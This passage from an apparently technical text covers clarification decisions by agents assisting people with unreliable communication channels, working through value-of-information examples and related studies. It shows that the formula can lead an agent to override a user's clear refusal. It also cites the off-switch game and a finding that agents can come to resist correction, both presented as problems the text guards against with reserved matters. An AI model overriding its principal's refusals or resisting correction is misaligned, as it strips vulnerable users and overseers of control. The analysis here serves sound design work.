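An agent that can predict well what its principal wants still has to decide whether to act on the prediction. Suppose the Italian woman spells "concert". The orchestra she likes plays on Saturday and Sunday, and the agent is 80 per cent sure from her past choices that she means Saturday. It can buy the Saturday ticket, ask her which day she wants, wait until her channel works better, or do nothing. Decision theory compares such options by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

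### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early program that chose in this way. It ran inside Microsoft's email and calendar software. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

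Leaving questions aside, there are four possible outcomes: the user wants the action or doesn't, and the program takes it or doesn't. The program should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above

p* = L / (L + G)

where G is how much better acting is than doing nothing if the user wants the action, and L is how much worse it is if the user doesn't.

Suppose the right concert ticket is worth 10 to the woman and no ticket is worth 0. A ticket for the wrong day is worth −40, because nobody will refund the ticket, the wheelchair taxi or the extra carer's shift. The threshold p* is then 40/50, or 80 per cent. The agent is exactly 80 per cent confident that Saturday is the right day, so buying the Saturday ticket is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, the same as buying nothing.

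Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action, but worse than doing what the user wanted. It is therefore the best choice when the program is only moderately sure that the user wants the action. LookOut had two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and a higher one between asking and acting. Horvitz also recommended doing less but doing it correctly when the program was unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week. The concert agent could similarly put a free hold on a seat for each day, if the box office allows it.

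### What an answer is worth

Horvitz took the utility of asking as given. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate it from what the agent would do with the answer. The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the agent's decision.

Their agent has a belief b, which gives a probability b(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want. U(θ, a) is the value of taking action a when the user wants θ. The expected utility of an action is

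EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

summed over everything the user might want. V(b) is the expected utility of the best action, which is what the agent gets if it decides now. If it first asks question q, it will receive some answer y and revise its belief to b_y, so it can expect

V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y)

summed over the possible answers. The value of the question, before and after subtracting its cost c to the user, is

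VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

NetVoI(q) = VoI(q) − c

Suppose a question places a burden of 2 on the woman, and the agent is certain to receive her answer correctly. The agent's best option without an answer is worth 0, but with her answer it always buys the right ticket, which is worth 10. The value of information is therefore 10. Subtracting the burden of 2 leaves a net value of 8, so the agent should ask.

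In practice a language model estimates most of the quantities. It lists what the user might want, with probabilities, and writes a few closed questions. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process, up to a set number of questions. It acts as soon as no question has a net value above zero.

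Dong and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agent had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, choose a flight for someone based on five of their earlier choices, and shop from requests with some details removed. They compared the rule with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. The rule needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

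The main reason is that the value-of-information agent takes the stakes into account. Identifying an animal correctly was worth 1, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In one pair of games, an agent with a 90 per cent confidence threshold asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while the value-of-information agent had the answer and stopped after about eight. With a patient, the confidence-threshold agent stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and got it right.

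The rule did badly when the penalty for asking a question was high, as it would be for a principal with a slow channel. On the two guessing tasks with Gemini, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05, but lost by 0.90 when the penalty was 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 scored by an agent that never asked, because the penalties outweighed what it gained from asking. The rule also relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that judges agents without relying on such estimates. Software calculates exactly how much worse a plan could be if the agent never learned a given fact, and the tests include facts that make no difference, to check whether the agent asks needless questions.

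*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. Its agent, REVOIR, treats a correction as another source of information with its own burden. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification in total, while the other methods needed more. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' unstated preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many.

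For most users, a good agent can ask fewer questions by acting first and letting the user object. The same reasoning favours asking first for the Italian woman, because correcting the agent takes her far more effort than answering a closed question.

### Wrong answers, delay and lasting mistakes

Dong and colleagues do not model answers that arrive wrong, the time an answer takes, or whether people can undo an action. The concert example shows how much each matters. Suppose the woman's answers arrive correctly 86.6 per cent of the time today. A technician will readjust the equipment overnight, which should raise this to 95 per cent, but waiting a day loses 1 unit of value because the good seats are selling.

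If the agent asks today, there are two possible answers:

- The answer "Saturday" arrives correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.693, and by mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.134 = 0.027. Buying the Saturday ticket in these cases adds 0.693 × 10 − 0.027 × 40 = 5.86.
- The answer "Sunday" arrives correctly with probability 0.173 and by mistake with probability 0.107. Buying the Sunday ticket would add 1.73 − 4.29, which is a loss, so the agent should buy nothing.

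Asking today is therefore worth 5.86 − 2, or about 3.9. If the agent waits and asks tomorrow, an answer of "Saturday" adds 0.76 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 = 7.2. An answer of "Sunday" is now reliable enough to act on and adds 0.19 × 10 − 0.04 × 40 = 0.3. Subtracting 2 for the question and 1 for the delay leaves 4.5, which is more than 3.9, so the agent should wait.

Now suppose everything is refundable, and her trouble and fees from a wrong ticket amount to only 5. Buying the Saturday ticket at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Asking today is worth 6.79 + 1.20 − 2, or about 6, and waiting is worth 7.55 + 1.70 − 3 = 6.25, so the agent should buy the ticket without asking.

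| Option | Wrong ticket costs 40 | Wrong ticket costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Buy for Saturday now | 0 | 7 |
| Ask today (86.6% accurate) | 3.9 | 6 |
| Wait and ask tomorrow (95% accurate) | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Ask today, if answers were always right | 8 | 8 |

If the answers were perfect, asking would be best in both columns. When the tickets are refundable, not asking is better only because of the errors in her channel.

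*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents whose memory of a user someone may have tampered with, proves a rule that gives the same result more quickly. When the agent must choose between two options and will follow whatever answer it gets, it should ask only if its own chance of being wrong is greater than the channel's error rate plus the loss from asking, measured as a fraction of the difference between a right and a wrong choice. For the refundable tickets, that difference is 15 points and asking loses 2, or 13.3 per cent. The channel errs 13.4 per cent of the time, so the agent should ask only if its chance of being wrong is above 26.7 per cent. Its chance of being wrong is 20 per cent, so it should not ask.

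The tickets also illustrate quasi-option value, an idea from environmental economics. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and credits it to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Those papers consider development that destroys a natural area, since one can build later but can't restore the area if it turns out to have been valuable. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the idea to a similar result about business investment. Tomorrow's answer improves the agent's decision by 7.5 points if the tickets are non-refundable but by only 2.25 if they are refundable, before subtracting the 3 points lost by asking and waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only for the non-refundable tickets.

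Delay can also do lasting harm, for example when a treatable infection becomes dangerous. The agent should count such harm against waiting, and shouldn't assume that doing nothing always has a value of 0.

The agent also has to estimate how long it will wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents whose human is available only some of the time. If the chance of reaching the person on any day is *a*, the expected wait is 1/*a* days. The German man passed his practice test on 107 of 135 days, so an agent would have waited about 1.3 days on average to ask him a yes/no question. He produced intelligible text on only 44 days, so it would have waited about three days to ask a question he had to answer by spelling. If the woman's better session were three days away, waiting would be worth only 2.5, and the agent should ask today.

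Wang and colleagues also show that while a question is pending, an agent can work on other parts of the task, keep searching its records for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds it. How long it should search before asking depends on how much an interruption burdens the person. In one of their examples, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. An agent for someone with a slow channel should therefore check the calendar for a Sunday visitor before asking about the concert. Their model assumes that every answer is correct, so it would overestimate the value of asking this principal. Measurements are also scarce. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that several theoretical frameworks predict that the value of a question depends on its timing, but none of them measures it.

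The calculations so far assume that the agent can ask only one question. If it can repeat the question once after an unexpected "Sunday", waiting until tomorrow is worth about 5.5, while asking today, and again tomorrow if necessary, is worth about 5.1. Waiting is still better, provided that errors are independent.

### Why a poor channel gives the agent more freedom

The less accurate the principal's answers are, the less useful they are, and the sooner the agent should act without them. The table shows how sure the agent must be before buying a non-refundable ticket without asking is the best option, assuming that asking carries a penalty of 2 and waiting won't help.

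| Accuracy of her answers | Agent buys unasked if at least this sure | Chance of a wrong ticket at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 4% |
| 95% | 94% | 6% |
| 86.6% | 91% | 9% |
| 70% | 84% | 16% |
| 62.5% or less | 80% | 20% |

A person with the worst channel can thus face five times the risk of a lasting mistake that someone with a perfect channel faces, and is also the least able to report one. The arithmetic is correct, since an unreliable answer gives the agent less information. But it depends on the agent's confidence and its estimate of how much harm a mistake would do, and a principal who can barely object will seldom show it that either is wrong. The agent that counted unopposed evenings with the fan became 94 per cent sure when its evidence justified only 70 per cent, and under the formula that false confidence would be enough for it to buy the ticket.

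By the formula, the agent should sometimes ignore a clear refusal. Suppose the only performance is on Saturday, the ticket is refundable, and the agent is 80 per cent sure she wants to go. It asks her and receives a no. There is still a 38 per cent chance that she wants the ticket and the no is an error, so buying it is worth 0.38 × 10 − 0.62 × 5, or about 0.7, which is more than 0. The agent would buy the ticket whatever she answered, so under the formula it had no reason to ask her.

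Researchers on AI safety have studied a similar problem in a simplified model called the off-switch game. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human permit or stop it. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never does better by bypassing the human, because being stopped tells it that the action would have been bad. This changes when the human makes mistakes. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring to the human is

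Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the human permits the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should defer only if Δ is positive. It has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the human's choices closely follow the action's value, and less when the human often overrules it for no good reason.

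Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They add that this argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability", because her reasoning is intact. But the agent sees only the signal that arrives. If a fraction p of her signals arrive correctly, the slope π′ shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1, which is 0.73 at 86.6 per cent accuracy and zero at 50. At 86.6 per cent accuracy, if she means to overrule the agent 20 per cent of the time, she will appear to do so 28 per cent of the time. Both changes reduce Δ, just as poor judgement would, so an agent that applied this formula without asking where the errors came from would treat her like the toddler.

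The original game also assumes that feedback has no downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to the game's assumptions, such as adding a downside to feedback or repeating the game, can make agents resist correction.

Improving communication does not always make the best policy more deferential either. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider people and agents who know different things. In their example, only the user knows which of two operating systems a computer runs, and only the agent knows which one its file-deleting code fits. Code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one, but code for the new system crashes the old one. If the agent always asks, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old-system code immediately and asks only about new-system code, the average payoff is 1.75. Always asking does worse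 because a user with the old system can't see which code the agent has, and so would refuse even the code that works. The paper also proves that an optimal agent can defer less with a limited amount of communication than with none, so designers can't assume that a slightly better channel will make an agent defer more.

### Matters the agent never decides alone

One remedy is a fixed list of reserved matters, which the agent never decides without an answer from the principal, however sure it is. The list might include:

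- accepting or refusing medical treatment
- payments above a sum she has set
- changing where she lives or who cares for her
- messages that end a relationship or reveal her medical details
- changing the list itself, or who may act for her

The agent can treat a standing instruction as the principal's answer if it clearly covers the case. Otherwise, the agent needs a confirmed answer that she gave on a day when she passed the channel test. If the matter can't wait for such an answer, the agent should refer it to a person with the authority to decide.

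The list works because the agent doesn't weigh it against anything. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a formal version of this idea for AI systems in general. It ranks deference to people, along with some other safety goals, strictly above task success, so no amount of success can make up for a loss of deference. If departing from the list only carried a large penalty, a sufficiently confident agent could still judge that the benefits outweighed it.

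Another reason to require an answer is that a yes can give permission as well as information. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has authority to do. An answer has informational value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, its authority or the value of some action. On this account, a question can be worthwhile even if the agent is nearly certain of the reply, because it has no right to go ahead without one.

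The list makes the result worse when the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose non-refundable tickets are on it, and the agent is 98 per cent sure the woman wants Saturday. Buying the ticket at once is worth 9 points, while asking today and obeying the answer is worth 6.4. The list loses 2.6 points each time, and all 9 if she can't answer before the tickets sell out. It helps when the agent is overconfident. If the agent is really right only 80 per cent of the time, asking is worth 3.9 points and buying is worth nothing. On these numbers, the agent would have to be that overconfident about four times in ten for the list's gains to equal its losses.

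That is a poor trade-off for concert tickets, but a better one where the agent could badly misjudge the stakes. If the harm from a mistake were really 400, asking would be worth 5.4 and acting only 1.8, even if the agent were 98 per cent certain. An agent that had estimated the harm at 40 would have acted. So the list should be short, and limited to matters where a mistake could be very harmful or where the decision has to be hers.

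For other actions that nobody can undo, a milder rule sets the threshold as if her answers always arrived correctly. The agent would then buy the non-refundable ticket without asking her only if it was at least 96 per cent sure, however poor her channel was. If the agent is 93 per cent sure and her answers are as accurate as usual, she loses about 0.8 points under this rule.

### Who sets the numbers

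Dong and colleagues chose the rewards in their tests themselves, which is reasonable for a guessing game. In real life, these numbers determine how often the agent consults the principal. With the refundable tickets, an answer improves the decision by just under 1 point. If the penalty for asking is 2 points, the agent should buy the ticket without asking, and if it is 0.5, the agent should ask. A designer could stop the agent from asking such questions by raising the penalty, and no one would see a mistake in the records.

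The numbers should come from the principal as far as possible, since the standard is her will and preferences. A carer who has to read out the questions may overstate how much they burden the principal, and a company may overstate the benefit of buying things. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set its two thresholds directly. REVOIR also lets the user set the costs.

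Someone who answers yes or no can make comparisons more easily than she can fill in a table of utilities. The agent might ask, "Would you answer five questions to avoid one wrong message to your sister?" A yes means that a wrong message is at least five times as bad as a question. A few comparisons like this, perhaps one for each kind of decision, would be enough to adjust sensible defaults. The comparisons should also cover whether she likes to be asked. If being consulted about the concert is worth just over 1 point to her in itself, the agent should ask even about refundable tickets.

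The harm from a mistake also depends on whether anyone notices it. The ticket can be refunded only if the woman, or someone who knows what she wanted, finds out in time that the day is wrong. Suppose the loss is 5 if someone catches the mistake and 40 if nobody does. With a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the average loss is 22.5. Buying at once is then worth 3.5, asking today 4.3 and waiting 5.4, so the agent should wait. Buying at once is the best option only if someone would catch the mistake at least 86 per cent of the time. Before treating an action as reversible, an agent should therefore consider how likely someone is to notice a mistake in time, as well as whether a refund is available.

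### A procedure and four cases

These considerations can be combined into a short procedure:

1. If a standing instruction clearly covers the matter, follow it.
2. If the matter is on the reserved list, get a confirmed answer. If it can't wait, pass it to a person with the authority to decide.
3. Otherwise, estimate how likely each option is to be what she wants, using only her real answers. Estimate what a mistake would cost, including the chance that nobody catches it.
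4. Compare acting, asking now, waiting for a better session and doing nothing, and choose the one with the highest value. If nobody could undo the action, don't take it unasked unless the agent would be sure enough even with a perfect channel.
5. While waiting, take any small step that keeps her options open, and decide in advance what to do if no answer comes by the deadline.

Suppose first that the bedroom is at 28 °C and she has given no rule about it. She has usually wanted the air conditioning on such days, and the agent is 90 per cent sure she wants it now. Turning it on is worth 3 if she wants it. If she doesn't, a few minutes of cold air subtract 2, as long as a carer is there to notice. Acting is therefore worth 2.5 on average, while asking is worth at most 1 after subtracting the burden of the question. The agent should tell her what it is doing and turn on the air conditioning.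 Waiting until tomorrow wouldn't help, because the heat is a problem now.

A friend then writes to suggest a video call on Sunday. The agent is 80 per cent sure the principal would like it. The right reply is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −20, since the friend may be hurt or the principal may have to sit through a call she didn't want. Replying now has an expected value of 4, asking the principal today 4.4, and asking her tomorrow, when the channel should be better, 5.5. The agent should therefore tell the friend that the principal will answer tomorrow. If the friend has to know tonight, the agent should ask the principal today.

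The third case is a bill of €900 from the agency that supplies her carers. She has approved the same bill every month, and the agent is 97 per cent sure she wants to pay it. By the formula, paying is worth 8.5 and asking 6.2. But the sum is above her limit, so the agent has to ask. It can avoid asking every month by also proposing a standing instruction to pay this agency up to €950 a month, to the same account, until the end of the year. If an invoice arrives with a new account number, the agent should ask again and have someone phone the agency, because the change may be a sign of fraud.

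Finally, a doctor proposes doubling her evening sedative. Even if the agent is 95 per cent sure she would agree, it shouldn't answer for her or compare utilities, because treatment is on the list. It should test the channel, help the doctor put the question to her, and report what she has said about sedatives before, including that this one makes her write angry messages to her brother. If she can't answer today, the agent should tell the doctor when she will probably next be able to. The doctor can then judge whether the change can wait. If it can't, whoever has legal authority must decide.

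## Choosing and wording the few questions

Under the value-of-information rule that Dong and colleagues use, the best question for an agent to ask is the one whose answer is expected to improve its decision most. This is often not the question that would tell the agent most about its principal. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but couldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice.

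### Informative questions and useful ones

Researchers measure a question by its information gain, the number of bits by which the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that writes several candidate questions, simulates the answers and picks the question with the highest information gain.

Suppose the Italian woman's agent has bought her Saturday concert ticket and can ask one more question. It has no idea whether she would rather sit on the left or the right of the hall, so a correct answer would give it a full bit. But all the wheelchair spaces are on the left, so the answer can't change anything and the question is worth nothing. The agent is also 90 per cent sure that she will want to stay to the end rather than leave at the interval. A correct answer about this would give it only 0.47 bits, but could change when it books the taxi. If the taxi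 comes at the end and she wanted to leave early, she sits in discomfort for an hour, a loss of 20 points. If it comes at the interval and she wanted to stay, the driver charges for waiting, a loss of 5. Without asking, the agent should book the taxi for the end and expect to lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. Asking about the interval is therefore worth 2 points if the agent is certain to receive the correct answer, and about 1.1 if her answers are 86.6 per cent accurate.

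Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing what to ask when a factual question is ambiguous. They built one variant of their agent that maximised information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, both variants answered about as accurately as the original agent but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Information gain is still a good guide when the agent must identify one of several possibilities and mistaking any one for another is about equally bad. This is true of spelling and of finding out which of several small things she wants.

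### Eight possible wishes

On a warm evening the woman signals that she wants something, and the agent can think of eight things it might be: the air conditioning, the fan, the window open, a lighter blanket, the television, music, her head moved, or gel for her eyes. If all eight are equally likely, the agent should ask questions that halve the list each time, so that three answers always identify what she wants. It first asks whether she wants something to cool her, which covers the first four, then halves the remaining four twice.

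Now suppose the agent is 65 per cent sure that she wants the air conditioning, with each of the other wishes at 5 per cent. It should ask about the air conditioning first. If she says no, it asks whether she wants something else to cool her. If she does, it asks about the fan and then the window. If not, it asks whether she wants something to watch or hear, and then asks about one of the two wishes that remain.

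| Wish | Chance | Answers if the agent halves the list | Answers if it asks about the likeliest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning | 65% | 3 | 1 |
| Fan | 5% | 3 | 3 |
| Each of the other six | 5% | 3 | 4 |
| Average | | 3 | 2 |

If the other seven wishes are equally likely, this second plan beats halving the list whenever the favourite's chance is above 30 per cent. It also makes an error less likely overall. If each of her answers has an 86.6 per cent chance of arriving correctly, all her answers arrive correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the three answers that halving requires. The six people in twenty who want one of the last six things do worse under the second plan, with all their answers arriving correctly 56 per cent of the time.

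The second plan uses Huffman coding, a method for finding the sequence that needs the fewest yes/no questions on average. The method joins the two least likely possibilities into a group, adds up their chances, and repeats this with whatever is now least likely until one group contains everything. Each join then becomes a question, starting with the last. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) explains that the average is always less than the entropy plus one, where the entropy is the agent's initial uncertainty in bits. For these eight wishes the entropy is 1.92, so an average of two questions is close to the best possible.

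Questions chosen with a Huffman code can end on a no. If the woman rejects the television, the agent concludes that she wants music, although nobody has mentioned music to her. That is risky when any answer may be wrong and her real wish may not be on the list. The agent should name the last option and wait for a yes, which raises the average number of questions here from 2 to 2.15. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that even with this requirement, the best plan's average is between the entropy and the entropy plus one.

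Errors also change what the agent should do after a no. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) describes the case in which yes and no are equally likely to arrive wrong. The question that removes the most uncertainty still splits the probability in half, but the agent shouldn't rule anything out. After one no to the air conditioning, there is still a 22 per cent chance that she wants it, twice the chance of any other wish. So when the agent next asks whether she wants something to cool her, it should count the air conditioning among the possibilities, and it can ask about it again if she says yes.

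### Scanning for letters

People who spell with a single switch answer the same kind of question. In scanning, a screen or voice goes through groups of letters, and the person presses the switch when the right group comes up. *Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome with A Custom-Made Switch-Operated Voice-Scanning Communicator* describes a system for Lisa, a patient with badly impaired sight. A computer voice repeatedly reads the names of six groups, "A1" to "A6". Lisa presses a switch with her thumb to choose a group, and the voice reads the items in it.

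In this arrangement, the user says no by letting an item pass, so most of the effort is waiting. If the six groups were equally likely, a user would hear 3.5 group names on average, including the right one. Reading the most likely group first shortens the wait. The Italian woman and her partner had this in mind when they grouped letters by their importance in everyday Italian.

Roark, de Villiers and colleagues (2010), in *Scanning methods and language modeling for binary switch typing*, went further and gave each letter a Huffman code. A language model estimates how likely each letter is to come next, and the most likely letters get the shortest codes. After a "q", for example, "u" might need a single answer.

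The groups in a Huffman code can be odd mixtures, such as E, K and W. A screen can highlight all three at once, but a listener would have to hear and remember the whole group. *Twenty (simple) questions* shows how to avoid such groups. If the possibilities have a fixed order, the agent needs only two kinds of question, "Is it before M?" and "Is it M?", to keep the average number of questions within one of the entropy.

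*Alternative communication systems for people with severe motor disabilities* puts the speed of switch scanning at one or two words a minute. The survey gives a simple model of the time T it takes to select a word:

T = C × L × t

where C is the number of letters in the word, L is the number of actions for each letter and t is the time for each action. For a five-letter word with four answers a letter and nine seconds an answer, T is 180 seconds. A better code lowers L, and halving it saves 90 seconds a word.

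### How to word a question

A badly worded question can waste an answer even if the agent asks about the right thing. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how much effort agents' questions demanded of users. Two of the criteria were whether a message asked for one thing and whether the user could answer it without decoding jargon. Both matter more for someone who can answer only yes or no. If the agent asks "Shall I invite your cousin and book the extra carer?", a no could apply to the cousin, the carer or both. A principal who doesn't know a word in the question can't easily ask what it means. Negative questions can also be ambiguous, because people disagree about what a yes to "Don't you want the fan?" means.

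Every list needs a "none of these" option because, as already explained, the options offered can shape a person's wishes. The agent should also plan what to ask if she chooses it. Asking for the first letter of what she wants may rule out most of the agent's ideas at once, so it can do that instead of reading out three more guesses.

The agent should vary the order of the options, because errors make it more likely to record whichever comes first. If it reads out three options, takes the first yes, and the channel is random that day, it will record the first option half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third an eighth. But reading the most likely option first saves time, so for a fan or a blanket the agent can usually do that and shuffle the list now and then. When the choice matters more, it should shuffle every time, and reverse the order when it asks her to confirm. Letters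 should stay in a fixed order, because she already has the word in mind and needs to know where each letter comes.

The agent shouldn't build in a default either. "You'll have the fan as usual, won't you?" invites a tired person to agree, and "I'll book it unless you object" means a lost signal counts as consent.

Here is a question that breaks all these rules:

"I've provisionally confirmed the usual respite cover for Saturday and let your sister know. Is that OK, or would you rather reschedule?"

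It asks about the carer and the sister together, uses the jargon "respite cover", presents one answer as already settled and offers no third choice. A yes could mean that the arrangement is fine or that she wants to reschedule. The agent could ask instead:

"Your Saturday carer is away. Who should come instead? Marta? Paolo? Neither of them?"

The agent pauses after each name for a yes or no, and reverses their order when it asks her to confirm. If it needs to ask about her sister, it can do so separately.

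Questions can also be too vague. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes models that were given a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019 and asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount". One model asked the user for more context, got the same request back in other words, and gave a wrong figure. Another asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly. Even the second question is too open for someone who spells a letter a minute. Since the table covers only two years, the agent could ask "Do you mean 2019?" and learn the year from a yes or no.

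### Interruption budgets

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well agents do when they can ask only a few questions. They gave agents an interruption budget, which caps the number of messages asking the user for something optional. Messages that the rules require, such as checking a customer's identity, don't count. Once the agent has used its budget, the system refuses further questions and the agent proceeds with what it knows. To measure the burden on the user, they gave each conversation an attention cost:

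A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

summed over the questions q. The 1 is for interrupting at all. The effort term e(q) is 1 − r/20, where r is a readability score from 0 to 20. The term w(q) is 1 − v/10, where v scores from 0 to 10 how useful the answer seemed likely to be. A question gets a high v only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1.4, and the worst possible question costs 3. The full formula has weights on e and w, which the researchers set to 1.

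Eight models from OpenAI, xAI and Meta attempted 382 tasks in retail, airline, telecoms and shopping services, with three trials each. Without a budget, the agents averaged 2.84 questions per session and 49.4 points out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
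| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Limiting agents to one to three questions cut the attention they used by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward. The reward figures overstate the benefit of small budgets, because agents that never asked anything already earned much of that reward. A single question preserved only about half of what asking added (last column). However, questions beyond the third earned 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the models' average of 3.5. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a cap, reduced the attention used by only 16 per cent.

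The models differed greatly in how well they asked. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If one unit of attention is worth three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

Next, the researchers had agents check each question before sending it. The agent kept a word-for-word record of the user's replies and a summary of what it had found with its tools. A second call to the same model then approved the question, replaced it with a better one or blocked it. At the same budget, this cut the attention cost by a further 13 per cent and lowered the reward by less than a point. It removed 20 per cent of the least valuable questions but only 5 per cent of the most valuable. Without the record and summary, checking removed good and bad questions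 alike, and the agents received less reward at the same attention cost. On the shopping tasks, the check sometimes mistook an option listed on a product page for something the shopper had asked for.

The attention cost depends on a language model's scores, but it broadly matched the judgements of two human annotators. They compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75 per cent of their clear judgements they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. Pointless questions explained these judgements better than long questions did.

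GPT-5.5 played the users in the tasks. These simulated users answered fluently and could give several facts at once, and the agents' messages contained about two questions each. The results also depended on how much the users volunteered. With GPT-6-Astra and a budget of one, checking against memory raised the reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the tests' original instructions.

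### Training agents to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions, but they need a way to score each one. Li and colleagues use what they call counterfactual information gain:

IG = log P(y | with the reply) − log P(y | without the reply)

where y is the correct final answer and P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives it. If the reply raises that probability from 20 to 80 per cent, the question scores log 4, or about 1.4. The copy has to be fixed because otherwise the score shifts as the model learns.

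This score rewards good questions but doesn't train the model to judge when to ask. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus for asking when a request was ambiguous, and a penalty for asking when it was clear or not asking when it was ambiguous. On questions about financial tables, their trained model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Without the bonus and penalty, it asked on only 17 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

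Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. They rewarded the model when the user's reply made the user's true goal more probable. The average success rate of five agents on retail and airline tasks rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. When they instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be good, the agent they tested did worse than with no questions.

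Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions. Success rose from about 15 per cent with no questions to over 21 per cent with a cap of about 16, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that extra exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar plateau in software engineering, where the share of answerable questions fell as the number of questions grew. Deng and colleagues' peak came at a far higher number than Zhang and colleagues' budgets allowed, but it marks only where more questions stop helping the agent and doesn't account for the user's effort in answering them.

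Huang and colleagues train the agent directly on how useful its questions are. They measure a question's value by running the agent several times with the question and several times without it, from the same point in a task, and taking the difference in average results. An agent that ignores the answer therefore earns no credit for asking. Their method had the highest average score in all ten of their test settings, by up to 13.2 percentage points.

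### When in a task to ask

An answer is less useful once the agent has done work that depends on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this on 84 tasks from which researchers had removed one necessary fact. They supplied the fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the agent's expected actions, in more than 6,000 runs with four models.

The clearest results came from short tasks with software tools. Agents that were never told the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for agents told at the start. The rate was 78 per cent when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through the task, 50 per cent at three-tenths, and 39 per cent at seven-tenths, which was no better than if they were never told. Facts about which data to use lost their value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point.

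On software repair tasks, agents that learned the goal after nine-tenths of the work succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those that never learned it. The abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked is therefore too strong. The samples were also small, and the steep decline in the value of learning the goal is based on 18 combinations of task and model.

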